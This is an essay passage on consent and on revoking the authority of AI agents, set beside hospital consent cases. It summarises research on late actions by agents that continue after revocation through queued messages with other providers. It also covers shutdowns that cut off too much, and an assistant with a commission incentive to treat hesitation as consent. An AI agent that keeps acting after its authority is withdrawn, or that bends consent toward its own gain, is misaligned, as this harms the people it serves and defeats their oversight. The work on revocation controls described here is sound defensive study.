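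Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes the agent's access and detects that the local program has closed. The task seems to be over, but the agent has already put a message in another provider's queue and made a reservation there, and a remote worker can still act on them. They therefore want each provider to install a block at the point where an action takes effect. In a small set of constructed tests, three runs without such blocks let a late action through, and four runs with them stopped it.

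Their system reports that the old authority can cause no further protected actions, that some work is still live, or that it can't determine which. It never counts missing evidence or an expired time limit as success. Hospitals could do the same. If a patient tells a night nurse that she no longer wants tomorrow's operation, writing it in her notes doesn't show that the surgeon knows. Someone has to check with the patient, or at least with the ward, just before the anaesthetic. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that software agents check their authorisation before every privileged action, not just at the start of the task.

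Revoking permission can also cut off too much. Suppose two departments have each authorised a shared booking agent, and one of them withdraws. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, point out that shutting the agent down would interrupt work the other department still wants. If only the withdrawing department had authorised the agent, and the agent had passed work to another company's agent, a shutdown limited to the department's own systems would not reach that second agent. Under their rule, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of permissions connects it to someone entitled to grant it. In tests on 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, their method preserved all 320 shared agents that a simpler method would have cut off.

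They also warn against checking withdrawals one at a time. If both departments withdraw permission at once, a program that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other department's permission as still in force and leave the agent running. Checking the withdrawals together shows that the agent has no permission left.

A rule that any one permission is enough suits a shared booking system, but not decisions about a person's body. If a woman and her daughter have both told an assistant program to arrange the woman's surgery, and the woman changes her mind while she has capacity, the program shouldn't continue on the daughter's permission alone. Liu and colleagues recognise that other kinds of authority need other rules. In this case, the program should trace every permission back to the patient, since only she can consent to the surgery.

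Revocation may not undo what other people have already relied on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a user who has presented an AI agent as authorised can still be bound by its deal with someone who didn't know she had revoked its authority. The paper proposes recording when she revoked it and when the news reached each other party, so that everyone can see how long the gap was and who should bear the loss.

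Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, draw on more of agency law than its rules on revocation. They suggest treating the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, without applying it directly to software. They find that current work on making AI systems follow human values neglects an agent's duty of loyalty to the principal. Loyalty matters for consent because an assistant that earns a commission on every booking has a reason to treat a hesitant answer as a yes.

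### Which inputs need human judgment

A program can check signatures, witnesses and dates, including expiry dates. It can check whether an assessor works for the treating team and whether each recipient has confirmed a revocation. It can also do the arithmetic in the rule for doubt and block the process while a required entry is missing.

People have to supply most of the rest. The case of the 82-year-old who wanted to go home showed that someone has to talk to the patient to judge whether she understands her situation. Someone also has to judge whether a husband's demand is a threat he has no right to make, and whether his wife sincerely wants what she is asking for. Deciding whether a refusal of chemotherapy covers a new daily tablet requires some idea of why the patient refused. A sensor could have recorded that the Dutch woman sat up during euthanasia, but not whether she was resisting.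 The values of *F* and *O* are moral judgments, even when they are written as numbers.

London and Heidari make a similar point about their mathematical model of how AI systems can help or wrong people. They offer it as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and don't currently intend it for automated checks.

The design of the form affects how carefully people make these judgments. A box marked "capacity: yes/no" encourages a quick tick, which a program will then treat as a fact. The form should require the assessor's name, the evidence and how sure they were, and it should allow "unsure" as an answer. If the assessor is unsure about capacity, the program can apply the rule for doubt. If they are unsure whether the person is under pressure, the program should prompt someone to see the person alone. If nobody is sure whether an old permission covers what they are about to do to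 the person, they should treat it as though it doesn't.
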